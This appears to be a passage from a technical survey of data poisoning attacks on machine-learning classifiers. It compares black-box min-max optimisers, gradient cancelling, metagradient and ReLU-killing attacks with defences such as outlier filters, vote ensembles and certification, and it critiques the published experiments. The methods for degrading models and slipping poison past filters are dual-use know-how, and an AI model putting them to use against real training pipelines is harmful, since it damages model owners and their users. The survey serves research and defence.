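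The bounds in the table use two kinds of stationary point. The ZO-Min-Max bound is for the pair $(\delta,\theta)$, as in the theorem above, while the others are for the training loss after full training as a function of $\delta$ alone, which is closer to what the attacker cares about. In the strongly convex case, a pair must be accurate to $\gamma/\kappa$ to guarantee an accuracy of order $\gamma$ on this stricter measure. ZO-AGP's original bound is $d\gamma^{-4}$ for pairs, which An and colleagues converted to the $d\gamma^{-8}$ in the table.

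The example column suggests that a penalty of 0.001 is too weak for the strongly convex theory to be useful. With exact losses, ZO-GDEGA's bound is $\kappa^2d\gamma^{-2}$ if it relies on strong convexity and $d\gamma^{-6}$ if it does not. Apart from constants, the second is smaller whenever $\kappa$ exceeds $\gamma^{-2}$, which is 100 here. The example's $\kappa$ is above that threshold, so an attacker would get a better guarantee by ignoring the penalty's curvature.

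It is unclear how many of these loss evaluations are necessary. When An and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved a lower bound for zeroth-order methods on min-max problems that are non-convex in the outer variable. For methods that use noisy gradients, *Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, the number of gradient evaluations must grow at least in proportion to $\kappa$, which an existing method already achieves. The proof does not cover loss-value methods, but their factors of $\kappa^2$ to $\kappa^6$ are much larger than the factor of $\kappa$ achieved with gradients.

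Gradients also help when the loss is merely convex in $\theta$. *Efficient Single-Loop Stochastic Algorithms for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of iterations from order $\gamma^{-6}$ to $\gamma^{-4}$. Its algorithm occasionally computes the full gradient and otherwise updates its last estimate from a few samples, so the sampling noise does not build up. An attacker needs white-box access or a surrogate to use it.

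All these methods assume a smooth loss, which excludes the hinge loss of support vector machines because it has a kink. Shi and Luo drop this assumption. Their algorithms look for points that are nearly stationary when the slopes within a small radius are averaged. The bound for the single-loop version grows with the cube of the number of variables, so 200 variables give a factor of 8 million, compared with 200 for most of the methods that assume smoothness.

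### Loss values and the full bilevel problem

An attacker limited to loss values can also work on the original problem of choosing $\delta$ to raise the trained model's validation loss. *Optimal Zeroth-Order Bilevel Optimization* (Aghasi, Kwon and Ghadimi, 2025) gives two algorithms for problems of this form.

One algorithm estimates every part of the hypergradient formula from loss values, including the Hessian, which it gets from second differences. In the regression at $\delta=2$ and $\theta=0.625$, the attacker would add the losses at $\theta+\mu$ and $\theta-\mu$, subtract twice the loss at $\theta$, and divide by $\mu^2$ to get 3.2, the exact curvature. But with 100 parameters, the Hessian has 10,000 entries, and estimating it through random directions is very noisy. The number of loss evaluations grows with the cube of the dimension. The earlier *Fully Zeroth-Order Bilevel Programming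 via Gaussian Smoothing* (2024) gave the first proven bound for this setting, which grows with the fourth power.

The other algorithm avoids second derivatives by turning training into a penalty. For poisoning, the attacker would solve

$$\max_{\delta,\theta}\ \Big[L_{\text{val}}(\theta)-\Lambda\big(g(\delta,\theta)-\min_{\theta'}g(\delta,\theta')\big)\Big]$$

The expression in round brackets measures how far $\theta$ is from being fully trained. It is zero for a trained model and positive otherwise, so a large multiplier $\Lambda$ forces $\theta$ close to the parameters that training would produce. The attacker maintains two models. One, $\theta'$, minimises the training loss as usual. The other, $\theta$, does almost the same but sacrifices a little training loss to raise the validation loss. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient with respect to $\delta$ is then

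$$\Lambda\big(\nabla_\delta\, g(\delta,\theta')-\nabla_\delta\, g(\delta,\theta)\big)$$

The attacker can estimate both terms from loss values. In the regression at $\delta=2$, ordinary training gives $\theta'=0.625$. With $\Lambda=10$, the other model has $\theta=0.6$, and the formula gives a gradient of 0.184. Raising $\Lambda$ to 100 changes $\theta$ to 0.6226 and the gradient to 0.1766, which is closer to the true hypergradient of 0.1758.

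Aghasi and colleagues prove that this method needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ evaluations. Their $\epsilon$ limits the squared length of the gradient, so the bound in our notation is $d\gamma^{-4}$. The stochastic version of ZO-GDMSA has the same dependence on dimension and accuracy, so by this measure, replacing test loss with training loss doesn't reduce the number of evaluations the attacker needs.

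The theory requires $\Lambda$ to be at least four times the ratio of the validation loss's smoothness to the training loss's strong convexity. For a logistic regression with $\lambda=0.001$ and a validation loss with smoothness 1, the minimum is 2,000. At that value the two models are almost identical, so the attacker has to multiply the tiny difference between their gradients by 2,000, which also multiplies any error in it. Aghasi and colleagues cancel much of the noise by using the same random directions and samples for both models, but each model still needs enough training for the difference to be meaningful.

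The attacker also needs validation data, or a way to query the validation loss at parameters they choose. The training loss must be strongly convex in $\theta$, as ZO-Min-Max also requires, so neither guarantee extends to neural networks.

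## What the black-box min-max experiments found

The convergence theorem for ZO-Min-Max gives no useful guarantee at the published settings, so the evidence that the attack works has to come from experiments. Since 2020, at least four groups have applied min-max optimisers to a poisoning problem, three of them using only loss values. Some report large drops in accuracy, but it is often unclear what those figures measure.

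### The 2020 experiment

Liu and colleagues used the synthetic data described earlier, with 1,000 samples, 100 normally distributed features and a label that depends on the sum of the features. The learner was a logistic regression with $\lambda=0.001$, trained on 700 samples and tested on the other 300. The attacker added the same perturbation to 105 of the training samples and could shift each feature by up to $\varepsilon=2$, a very large change for these data. Liu and colleagues ran the attack for 50,000 steps with $q=5$ random directions per gradient estimate, and averaged the results over 10 trials with random starting points.

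The model trained on clean data had a test accuracy of 94%, and the attack lowered this to below 70%. A white-box version of the algorithm, which used exact gradients, did about the same damage, so the attacker lost little on this problem by estimating gradients from loss values.

The experiments also varied the number of directions, $q$, and measured the stationary gap, which is the length of the vector $G$ from the convergence theorem. With more than about five directions, the attack came close to the white-box solution, although the gap levelled off above zero, as the theorem predicts. At these settings, the theorem is informative only with more than 400 directions, so the algorithm works much better here than its worst-case analysis suggests.

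Liu and colleagues report that poisoning only 5% of the training data significantly reduced test accuracy.

The experiments compared ZO-Min-Max with STABLEOPT, the min-max version of Bayesian optimisation, on two problems. The first was a polynomial in two variables, taken from the paper that introduced STABLEOPT. Both methods started from the same point and made the same number of queries per step, and ZO-Min-Max got closer to the known optimum in less time. The second was data poisoning, where ZO-Min-Max lowered the learner's test accuracy much further than STABLEOPT did within 500 seconds.

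Comparing the methods by computing time favours ZO-Min-Max, because STABLEOPT's Bayesian optimisation uses a lot of computation to choose each query, and queries here are quick to evaluate. If each query required retraining, the number of queries would matter more, and ZO-Min-Max made 600,000. The comparison does show that STABLEOPT is a poor choice when there are 100 features and queries are quick to evaluate.

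### Later tests

In 2024, An and colleagues generated 2,000 samples in the same way and poisoned 10% of the training set, again with $\varepsilon=2$. They compared their extragradient method, ZO-GDEGA, with ZO-AGP. When they varied the poisoned fraction from 5% to 20%, ZO-GDEGA's poison left the model 2.1 to 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ZO-AGP's did. On epsilon_test, a public dataset of 100,000 samples with 2,000 features, the difference between the two attacks was about 8 points.

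ZO-GDEGA estimates three gradients per step and ZO-AGP only two, so comparing them by number of steps favours ZO-GDEGA. But ZO-GDEGA also did more damage in the same computing time. ZO-AGP could have been a stronger baseline. Its theory assumes exact loss values, but An and colleagues gave it mini-batch estimates and the same settings as their own method. They compared ZO-GDEGA with ZO-Min-Max only on a different task, so it is unclear which is the better poisoning attack.

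The paper's theory does not quite cover the experiment. Its guarantee for losses that are merely convex requires $\theta$ to stay in a bounded set, but the poisoning problem in the experiment puts no limit on $\theta$.

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reused the 2020 design to test four white-box attacks, which compute gradients but solve the same min-max problem. With 10% of the training data poisoned and only 200 steps, they report test accuracies of 0.38 and 0.40 for their two new algorithms and 0.45 and 0.49 for two older ones. Guessing would be expected to score 0.50. The runs took 3 to 10 seconds.

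In 2026, Shi and Luo tested their methods for non-smooth losses on three public datasets with 22 to 300 features and 32,561 to 49,990 samples. They used a hinge loss, a poisoned fraction of 15% and $\varepsilon=2$. In their version, the model is chosen before the perturbation, so the experiments test robust training rather than poisoning. They report neither test accuracy nor results for a competing method.

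| Test | Data | Poisoned fraction | Attacker uses | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 synthetic samples | 15% | Loss values | Accuracy falls from 94% to below 70% |
| An and colleagues | 2,000 synthetic samples | 5–20% | Loss values | 2.1–7.6 points below ZO-AGP |
| An and colleagues | epsilon_test | 10% | Loss values | About 8 points below ZO-AGP |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,000 synthetic samples | 10% | Gradients | Accuracy of 0.38–0.49 |
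| Shi and Luo | Three public datasets | 15% | Loss values | Worst-case training loss converges |

### How much each poisoned sample counts

As noted earlier, the training loss that Liu and colleagues print in their appendix averages the poisoned and clean samples separately:

$$g(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i\ \text{poisoned}}\ell(\theta;z_i+\delta,t_i)+\frac{1}{n-n'}\sum_{i\ \text{clean}}\ell(\theta;z_i,t_i)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

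A poisoned sample therefore has $(1-\rho)/\rho$ times the weight of a clean one. This is 5.7 times at a poisoned fraction $\rho$ of 15%, 9 times at 10% and 19 times at 5%.

In the mean-estimation example, moving 10% of the samples from 0 to 2 gave a test loss of 0.04 with an ordinary average. With separate averages, the same data give an estimate halfway between the groups, at 1, and a test loss of 1, which is 25 times as large.

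Under the printed formula, the poisoned samples have half the total weight whether they make up 15% or 5% of the data. If the code follows this formula, the experiment cannot show how little data an attacker needs to control against an ordinary learner.

Jiang and colleagues and Shi and Luo give the same separate averages. An and colleagues divide the training data into a poisoned and a clean subset and name the cross-entropy loss, but they do not specify how they weight the subsets when describing the experiment. Not all poisoning research uses separate averages. In the bilevel attack on logistic regression by Moreira Costa and colleagues, the learner minimises a plain sum over all the samples, so each one has the same weight.

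### What a simple shift would do

None of the four tests compares the optimised perturbation with a simple one, such as lowering every feature by 2 or shifting each feature up or down at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the algorithm and how much from the size of the allowed change.

The synthetic data are simple enough that we can estimate the answer. Suppose the attacker lowers every feature of 105 training samples by 2, half of these samples have label 1, and the learner trains with an ordinary average. We can split $\theta$ into two parts. The first has length $a$, gives every feature the same weight, and carries all the information about the label, because the label depends on the sum of the features. The second, $w$, covers the remaining 99 directions and fits only chance patterns in the training set.

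At $\theta=0$, the data pull $a$ upwards with a slope of about 0.40. The corrupted samples lie so far out that they raise the curvature in this direction from 0.25 to about 15, so $a$ settles near $0.40/15\approx0.026$. In the other directions the shift changes nothing. The curvature there is still 0.25, and random variation among 700 samples gives $w$ a length of about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{99}{700}}\approx0.75$$

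The trained $\theta$ is therefore about 88 degrees from the correct direction. On these data, the error rate of a linear classifier with no constant term is this angle divided by 180 degrees, so its accuracy is about 51%. A similar calculation for a poisoned fraction of 5% gives an accuracy of about 54%.

These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a fixed shift would push accuracy lower than the figure just below 70% that Liu and colleagues describe. They also suggest that the separate averages are not needed to explain the 2020 result, because with $\varepsilon=2$ and 100 features, an attacker can make this classifier nearly useless even when every sample has equal weight.

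The attacker would have to know that all the features push the label in the same direction. The method described earlier would reveal this in 200 loss queries, two per feature. With 700 samples and ordinary averaging, about 98 of the 100 signs would be right.

A random shift would be much weaker than the fixed one. If the attacker moves each feature up or down by 2 at random, the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the direction that determines the label. The learner can avoid most of the conflict by tilting $\theta$ about 6 degrees, which lowers accuracy by roughly 3 points. Beating the fixed shift would therefore be a better test of an optimiser than beating a random one, which would be easy.

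The min-max attack would move away from the fixed shift if it started there. For a shared perturbation, the gradient with respect to $\delta$ is a multiple of $\theta$. Since $w$ is much longer than $a$, nearly half the entries of $\theta$ are negative, and gradient steps would move the matching entries of $\delta$ away from $-2$. This raises the training loss, but it probably also makes the classifier more accurate, because the perturbation no longer completely blocks the useful direction. If so, raising the training loss on this benchmark can lower the test loss.

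### Which model's accuracy is it?

A fair test would freeze $\delta$, train a fresh model to convergence on the poisoned data and measure that model's accuracy, because a real victim trains its own model. Measuring the accuracy of the algorithm's own $\theta$ is easier, but the algorithm may not have finished training it.

It is unclear whether Liu and colleagues trained a fresh model on the poisoned data before measuring accuracy. They describe the model as "learnt from poisoned training data", which suggests they did, but they plot accuracy against the attack's iterations and do not describe a separate training procedure. Their test of regularisation also gives a reason to doubt that they trained a fresh model.

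In that test, raising $\lambda$ to 1 made the poisoned model more accurate but lowered the clean model's accuracy below 90%, as expected of fully trained models. The penalty suppresses the noise in $w$ much more than it shrinks $a$, where the curvature is already high. For the fixed shift, the same kind of estimate as before puts the poisoned accuracy at about 59%, up from 51%, and the clean accuracy at about 86%.

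When $\lambda$ rose further, both accuracies fell sharply. The accuracy of a fully trained clean model should instead level off at about 86%. Predictions depend only on the direction of $\theta$, and as the penalty grows very strong, $\theta$ gets shorter but its direction approaches a fixed one that gives this accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to poorer optimisation of the training loss, which implies that at least some of the models in this test had not converged.

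Incomplete training could affect the main result too. Gradient descent settles only if the step size times the curvature is below 2. With separate averages and every feature shifted by $-2$, the curvature at $\theta=0$ is about 100 in the direction that determines the label. The published step size for $\theta$ is 0.05, so the product is 5. Even with exact gradients, $a$ would keep jumping back and forth across its best value. That value is close to zero, so $a$ would keep changing sign, and the accuracy of the algorithm's own $\theta$ would be above or below 50% depending on when the run stopped. With an ordinary average, the product is 0.76, so $a$ would settle.

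This matters most for the results of Jiang and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of "the generated models" and do not mention retraining. Their lowest accuracy, 0.38, is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the test set had 300 samples, as in the 2020 design, the accuracy of a model that guesses would typically vary by about 3 points around 0.50, and 0.38 is 12 points below that.

On these balanced data, a model with 38% accuracy has learned something about the labels, because reversing every prediction would give 62%. For a fully trained model to be this inaccurate, the attacker has to make $a$ clearly negative. The separate averages make the sign easier to reverse. If the attacker lowers every feature by 2, $a$ changes sign once about 54% of the corrupted samples have label 1, compared with 63% under ordinary averaging. But $a$ would still be tiny compared with $w$, so a fully trained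 model's accuracy would stay within about one percentage point of 50%. An accuracy of 0.38 therefore looks more like a result of unfinished training than the damage a victim would suffer.

Poisoning can push a model's accuracy below chance in other settings. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) attacks logistic regression by flipping labels at each training step. Flipping 0.1% of the labels per step lowered accuracy by 6%, and some models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could flip up to 25%. But that attacker can adapt to the current model at each step, whereas a min-max poisoning attacker has to choose one perturbation before the victim starts training.

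### Poisoning as a benchmark for optimisers

In fairness, all four papers are mainly about optimisation algorithms, and poisoning is one of their test problems. An unusual weighting does no harm when the aim is to compare optimisers, because every algorithm faces the same objective. It also does not matter that $\varepsilon$ is unrealistically large or that a simple shift would do more damage. Liu and colleagues plot the stationary gap, and An and colleagues plot both the gap and the objective, which are suitable measures for this comparison.

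But the reply does not justify using test accuracy to rank the algorithms. The algorithms maximise training loss, and a better solution to that problem can leave test accuracy higher. An and colleagues find that ZO-GDEGA's poison lowers accuracy more than ZO-AGP's. ZO-GDEGA may solve the min-max problem better, or it may stop at a different point that happens to be more harmful. One could tell which by training a new model to convergence on the data with each final perturbation and comparing the remaining training losses.

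Three of the four tests also use normally distributed features and essentially the same labelling rule, so they mostly repeat one experiment with different algorithms and provide less evidence than four independent tests would. In this design, every feature is equally informative, and a shared shift can act on all 100 at once. Real datasets often have a few informative features and many weak ones, which could make them easier or harder to poison.

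Moreira Costa and colleagues tested their bilevel attack more widely, on eight binary classification datasets, and it degraded performance on most of them. Their attacker injected samples and knew the model and data, so the results are not directly comparable with those for ZO-Min-Max. A similarly broad test of the black-box attack would use several real datasets, a fresh model trained with an ordinary average, and the fixed and random shifts at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$.

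## How much damage has been shown: neural networks and defended learners

The black-box min-max attacks lowered the accuracy of linear models trained on unchecked data. Neural networks and learners that check their data are harder to damage, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from white-box attacks.

### Gradient cancelling and its threshold

Total gradient descent ascent, the 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues, lowered the accuracy of three digit classifiers by 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points. It did somewhat more damage on CIFAR-10, where adding 3% poisoned images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%. Flipping labels by a fixed rule lowered accuracy by only 0.16 points.

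*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) tests an attack that overwrites a trained model's parameters directly instead of poisoning the data. A relative change of at most 50% in the parameters lowered the accuracy of the digit classifiers by 20 to 25 points. Total gradient descent ascent moved the parameters of both neural networks further but did less than a tenth of the damage. Much more harmful parameters therefore exist close to the trained ones, and the attacker has to make training end at them.

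*Gradient cancelling* uses such parameters as a target. The attacker adjusts the injected samples until their gradient at the target cancels the gradient of the clean data, so gradient descent stays at the target if it reaches it.

Cancellation is not always possible. For logistic regression, let $u$ be $z^\top\theta$ for a sample with label 1 and $-z^\top\theta$ for one with label 0, so that $u$ is positive when the model is right. Multiplying the sample's gradient by $\theta$ gives

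$$\theta^\top\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\frac{-u}{1+e^{u}}$$

This is positive for samples that the target gets wrong. For samples that it gets right, it is negative but never below $-0.278$, the value at $u\approx1.28$. If the clean samples average $A>0$, the attacker can bring the total to zero only by injecting enough samples:

$$\frac{n'}{n}\ \ge\ \tau=\frac{A}{0.278}$$

Here $n$ counts the clean samples and $n'$ the injected ones. Below the threshold $\tau$, no choice of poisoned data can produce the target.

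Suppose the clean samples lie at $z=1$ with label 1 and at $z=-1$ with label 0. Targets of $\theta=-1$ and $\theta=-0.01$ both misclassify every sample, but the threshold is 2.63 poisoned samples per clean sample for $\theta=-1$ and only 0.018 for $\theta=-0.01$. The threshold therefore applies to a particular set of parameters, not to a level of accuracy.

The limit on feature values can matter more than $\tau$. The target that needs fewer poisoned samples requires them to lie at about $z=\pm128$. If features cannot go beyond $\pm3$, the attacker needs more than a third as many poisoned samples as clean ones to reverse the predictions, whichever target they choose.

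For neural networks, a budget above the threshold is necessary but not sufficient for reaching the attacker's target. Lu and colleagues report a threshold of 1.29 for their ResNet-18 target, using the two-class formula because it predicted the results better. The limit they prove for ten classes is roughly 0.33. An attacker can still do much of the damage without reaching the target: with a budget of 0.03, gradient cancelling lowered the network's accuracy by 13.73 points, while the target itself lowers it by 21.69.

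The table gives the drops on handwritten digits in percentage points, at a 3% budget. In the last column, the attacker keeps pixel values within the range of the clean images.

| Victim | Total gradient descent ascent | Gradient cancelling | Gradient cancelling, pixels limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 22.79 | 11.28 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |

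Up to half of the damage came from pixel values that no clean image contains, and a learner could remove those by clipping its inputs.

### Metagradient poisoning

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, raise the validation loss directly, without a target. Their attacker could replace 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) with any valid pixel values and change their labels. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, which is about 1,400 more errors on the 10,000 test images.

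Gradient cancelling caused a drop of less than 1 point in the same test. Earlier drops were larger, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that pixel values be valid. Labels may explain part of the gap between the two attacks, since gradient cancelling kept them fixed in the 2023 experiments.

At each step, the attack trains a new model from random starting parameters on the reshuffled data, computes the metagradient with respect to all the poisoned samples, and moves each pixel up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of its metagradient. The main difficulty was that metagradients of ordinary training runs were often infinite or gave no useful direction, so Engstrom and colleagues changed the learner to make its final parameters respond more smoothly to changes in the data. For example, they replaced max pooling with average pooling and divided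 the network's outputs by 10.

A real attacker cannot redesign the victim's network, so Engstrom and colleagues also tested the poison on a standard version of the learner, to which they had not fitted the attack. Inserting the poison into its training set lowered its accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the damage carried over. But this learner had the same clean data and a similar design, which makes it a much easier test of transfer than an unknown network trained on unknown data.

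How well poison transfers also depends on the surrogate. Lu and colleagues found that poison computed on a convolutional network worked against all three of their digit classifiers, but poison computed on logistic regression or the three-layer network did much less damage to the other models.

### Attacks with smaller budgets

Two other attacks report severe damage from 1% poisoned data or less, but the evidence for each has important limits.

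In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) let the attacker see the model's current parameters at every training step and add newly computed images to each batch. With 1% poisoned images, training on CIFAR-10 using plain stochastic gradient descent diverged in three of four runs. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update, the same attack lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. Someone who contributes to a model during training might have this access, but an attacker who must fix the data beforehand does not.

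*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026), the newest result, exploits a weakness of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every training sample receives no gradient and may never recover. The attack puts a copy of the network into a state that encourages such failures, constructs images whose gradients in that state match a chosen direction, and adds those images to the victim's training set.

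Adding 200 such images, all with the same label, to the 60,000 MNIST images (an addition of 0.33%) left a small network at 86–88% accuracy in most conditions after five passes through the data, compared with about 96% after clean training. This is a large effect for so few samples, but Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, and some networks recovered within the five passes. With 2,000 added images, 200 for each digit, accuracy returned almost to normal. If the damage were lasting and cumulative, ten times as many poisoned samples should have made it worse.

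Accuracy would also fall by about ten points if the network stopped recognising one of the ten digits. Accuracy for each digit would show whether that happened. If it did, the attack would be closer to disabling one class than to degrading the whole model.

### White-box and black-box results side by side

| Attack | Victim | Poisoned share | What the attacker changes | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
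| ZO-Min-Max, black-box | Logistic regression, synthetic data | 15% | Features of existing samples | Over 24 points |
| Total gradient descent ascent | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3% | Adds samples, keeps labels | 5.5 points |
| Gradient cancelling | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3% | Adds samples, keeps labels | 13.7 points |
| Metagradients | Image network, CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | Pixels and labels of existing samples | 14 points, or 10.2 on the standard learner |
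| Li and colleagues | Small network, MNIST | 0.33% | Adds samples with a chosen label | 8–10 points in most conditions |

The black-box attack caused the largest drop, but it targeted the easiest victim and used the most poisoned data. A fixed shift of the same size would probably have made that classifier nearly useless without any optimisation. The metagradient attack used valid images against a neural network and did more than half as much damage with one-sixth the share of poisoned data.

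The other attacks in the table all require white-box access, and replacing their gradients with estimates from loss values would be difficult. The metagradient attack adjusts 1,000 images of 3,072 values each, or about 3 million numbers. With five random directions per estimate, as in the 2020 black-box experiment, the error would be nearly 800 times as long as the gradient. Using the same perturbation for every image would reduce the problem to 3,072 numbers, but the metagradient result doesn't show how much damage that more restricted attack would do. Computing metagradients on a surrogate model looks more practical for an attacker without white-box access.

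### Outlier filters

An outlier filter deletes training samples that look unlike the rest of their class. Steinhardt and colleagues combine two rules. One removes samples that are too far from their class average in any direction. The other removes samples that are too far from it along the line joining the two class averages, because movement along this line makes one class look like the other.

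The error limits given earlier for 30% poisoned data are 7% on handwritten 1s and 7s (MNIST-1-7) and 10% on dogs and fish (Dogfish). They assume an ideal filter that uses the true class averages, which no real defender knows. These limits, called certificates, hold for any injection attack within the budget if the approximations behind them are accurate.

The same kind of filter failed to protect the sentiment classifier mentioned earlier, whose error rose from 12% to 23% with 3% poisoned data. The classifier was trained on IMDB film reviews, represented by 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to the label. The averages of the two classes are also close together. A poisoned review can therefore stay within the filter's permitted distances and still increase the classifier's error.

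Real filters have to estimate the class averages from data that may contain poison. Suppose a class's clean average is 0, and the filter removes samples further than $r$ from the estimated average. If the attacker adds half as many samples as the class contains, all at a point $x$, the estimated average moves to $x/3$. The poisoned samples are then only $2x/3$ away from it, so they pass the filter for $x$ up to $1.5r$.

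In two or more dimensions, the attacker can also rotate the line between the averages, which weakens the second rule. With 30% poisoned data and a filter fitted to the poisoned data, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and to 22% on Dogfish. Both errors far exceed the limits for the ideal filter. With at most 5% poisoned data, they could still certify that the damage was small. Bouaziz and colleagues note that later attacks also got past commonly used filters.

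However, the corrupted samples in the 2020 synthetic test can lie so far from the rest of the data that even a filter fitted to the poisoned data would probably catch nearly all of them.

For neural networks, defenders can look for unusual gradients instead of unusual features. A filter called Sever finds the direction in which the samples' gradients vary most and removes the samples that stand out along it. In the 2023 tests by Lu and colleagues, Sever reduced the damage from gradient cancelling to the convolutional network from 9.55 points to 5.55. When the attacker limited the pixel values, the reduction was smaller, from 5.87 points to 4.36. The limited attack did less damage without the filter, but its samples were harder to filter out.

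Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates do not cover neural networks, and computing them requires clean data. They are most useful for comparing defences at the design stage, on datasets the defender trusts.

### Training many models and taking a vote

A learner can also limit each sample's influence by splitting the training set into many parts, training a separate model on each, and predicting the label that gets the most votes. An injected sample enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label leads by 100 votes, an attacker with fewer than 50 samples cannot overturn the prediction. This guarantee holds for neural networks as well as linear models, and the defender does not need to recognise any poisoned samples.

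The drawback is that each model is trained on little data. Lu and colleagues tested this defence against gradient cancelling with a budget of 0.8%. Splitting the data among 1,200 three-layer networks reduced the damage from 2.25 points to 1.29, but it also lowered accuracy on clean data from 98.04% to 94.65%, a larger loss than the attack caused without the defence.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) suggests that so many parts may be unnecessary. Ordinary vote counting assumes that one poisoned sample can change a model's vote completely. If the defender instead certifies how each model responds to poisoning, a few parts can give much stronger guarantees. The paper also gives an exact certificate for infinitely wide neural networks, and this certificate can handle common image benchmarks. But the paper covers only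 label flips, and real networks have finite width.

### Does regularisation help?

Regularisation might keep poisoned samples from moving the model far from its clean solution, but whether this reduces the damage depends on the direction of the shift.

In the mean-estimation example, the correct answer is 0 and the poison moves the estimate to 0.2. Adding a penalty with $\lambda=0.4$ moves it back to 0.14 and lowers the test loss from 0.04 to 0.02. In the small regression, the correct slope is 1 and the attack works by shrinking it. The same penalty shrinks the slope further, from 0.625 to 0.5, and raises the clean loss from 0.141 to 0.25.

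The published evidence on whether regularisation protects against poisoning is mixed. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally raised the error of a poisoned spam filter. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, argue that experiments with a fixed penalty overstate learners' vulnerability, because a real learner can change the penalty strength $\lambda$ in response to the data. They found that the penalty weakened attacks on logistic regression when the learner tuned $\lambda$ while the attacker optimised the poison.

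*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* extends this result to neural networks and to a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters. Regularisation significantly reduced the error under attack without harming performance, but the learner needed a small trusted validation set to choose $\lambda$. In the two examples above, a learner with trusted data would choose a strong penalty when estimating the mean and no penalty in the regression, but one who tuned $\lambda$ on poisoned data could choose badly in both.

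Even a well-tuned penalty does not guarantee protection. Lu and colleagues prove that in least-squares regression, with or without a penalty, an attacker who can use unbounded features and labels can make the learner reach any target parameters with any positive share of poisoned data. The result does not apply to bounded perturbations, but it shows that regularisation alone is not a general defence.

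### Exact certification

Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates give an upper limit on damage, which may be well above what any attack can do. Sosnin and colleagues calculate the maximum damage exactly on small problems. They write the permitted data changes, every step of gradient descent and the final test predictions as a single *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For example, one variable is 1 if the attacker changes a given sample and 0 otherwise.

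The solver searches for damaging attacks while ruling out groups of attacks that cannot beat the best one found. The damage from any attack it finds is a lower limit on the worst case, and the attacks not yet ruled out give an upper limit. When the two limits meet, the solver has proved that no permitted attack does more damage than the best one found. If it runs out of time first, the upper limit is still valid.

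The experiments used a single linear layer, between 80 and 320 training samples, and at most ten features. Each run had an hour of computing time. On a two-dimensional dataset with 100 training samples, the solver proved the worst case only for five or fewer label flips. The search grows quickly with the number of flips, from about 75 million ways to choose five samples out of 100 to 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

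In another test, the attacker tried to keep the training loss high throughout training by changing the target values of up to 50 of 320 medical records. The best attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. This attacker's objective is closer to the min-max objective than to the bilevel one, because it rewards high training loss regardless of how the final model does on new data.

Each result also assumes fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of the training samples. A different random seed would need a new calculation.

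### Which guarantees cover black-box perturbation?

The white-box attacks use gradients, so their success does not show that an attacker who has only loss values could do the same damage. Guarantees against white-box attackers also apply to this attacker, as long as they cover the same changes to the data.

Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates assume that the attacker adds samples rather than perturbing existing ones. A defender could adapt them to perturbation when the corrupted subset is fixed in advance, as in the black-box formulation, by treating the untouched samples as the clean training set and the perturbed ones as injections. The perturbed samples would have to stay within the feasible set, and the defender would have to recompute the certificate for the smaller clean set, so the published figures of 7% and 10% do not apply directly.

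The certificates for infinitely wide networks and for 100 two-dimensional samples cover label flips, not changes to features. Sosnin and colleagues define bounded feature changes in their framework, but their experiments cover only label changes and free substitution, in which the attacker can replace samples with any points from a bounded region.

An attacker who can replace a sample with any point in that region can also make any smaller perturbation that stays within it. Their test on 80 flower measurements let the attacker replace any eight samples, so it covers black-box perturbation of up to eight samples. The test is much smaller than the 2020 black-box experiment, in which the attacker corrupted 105 samples.
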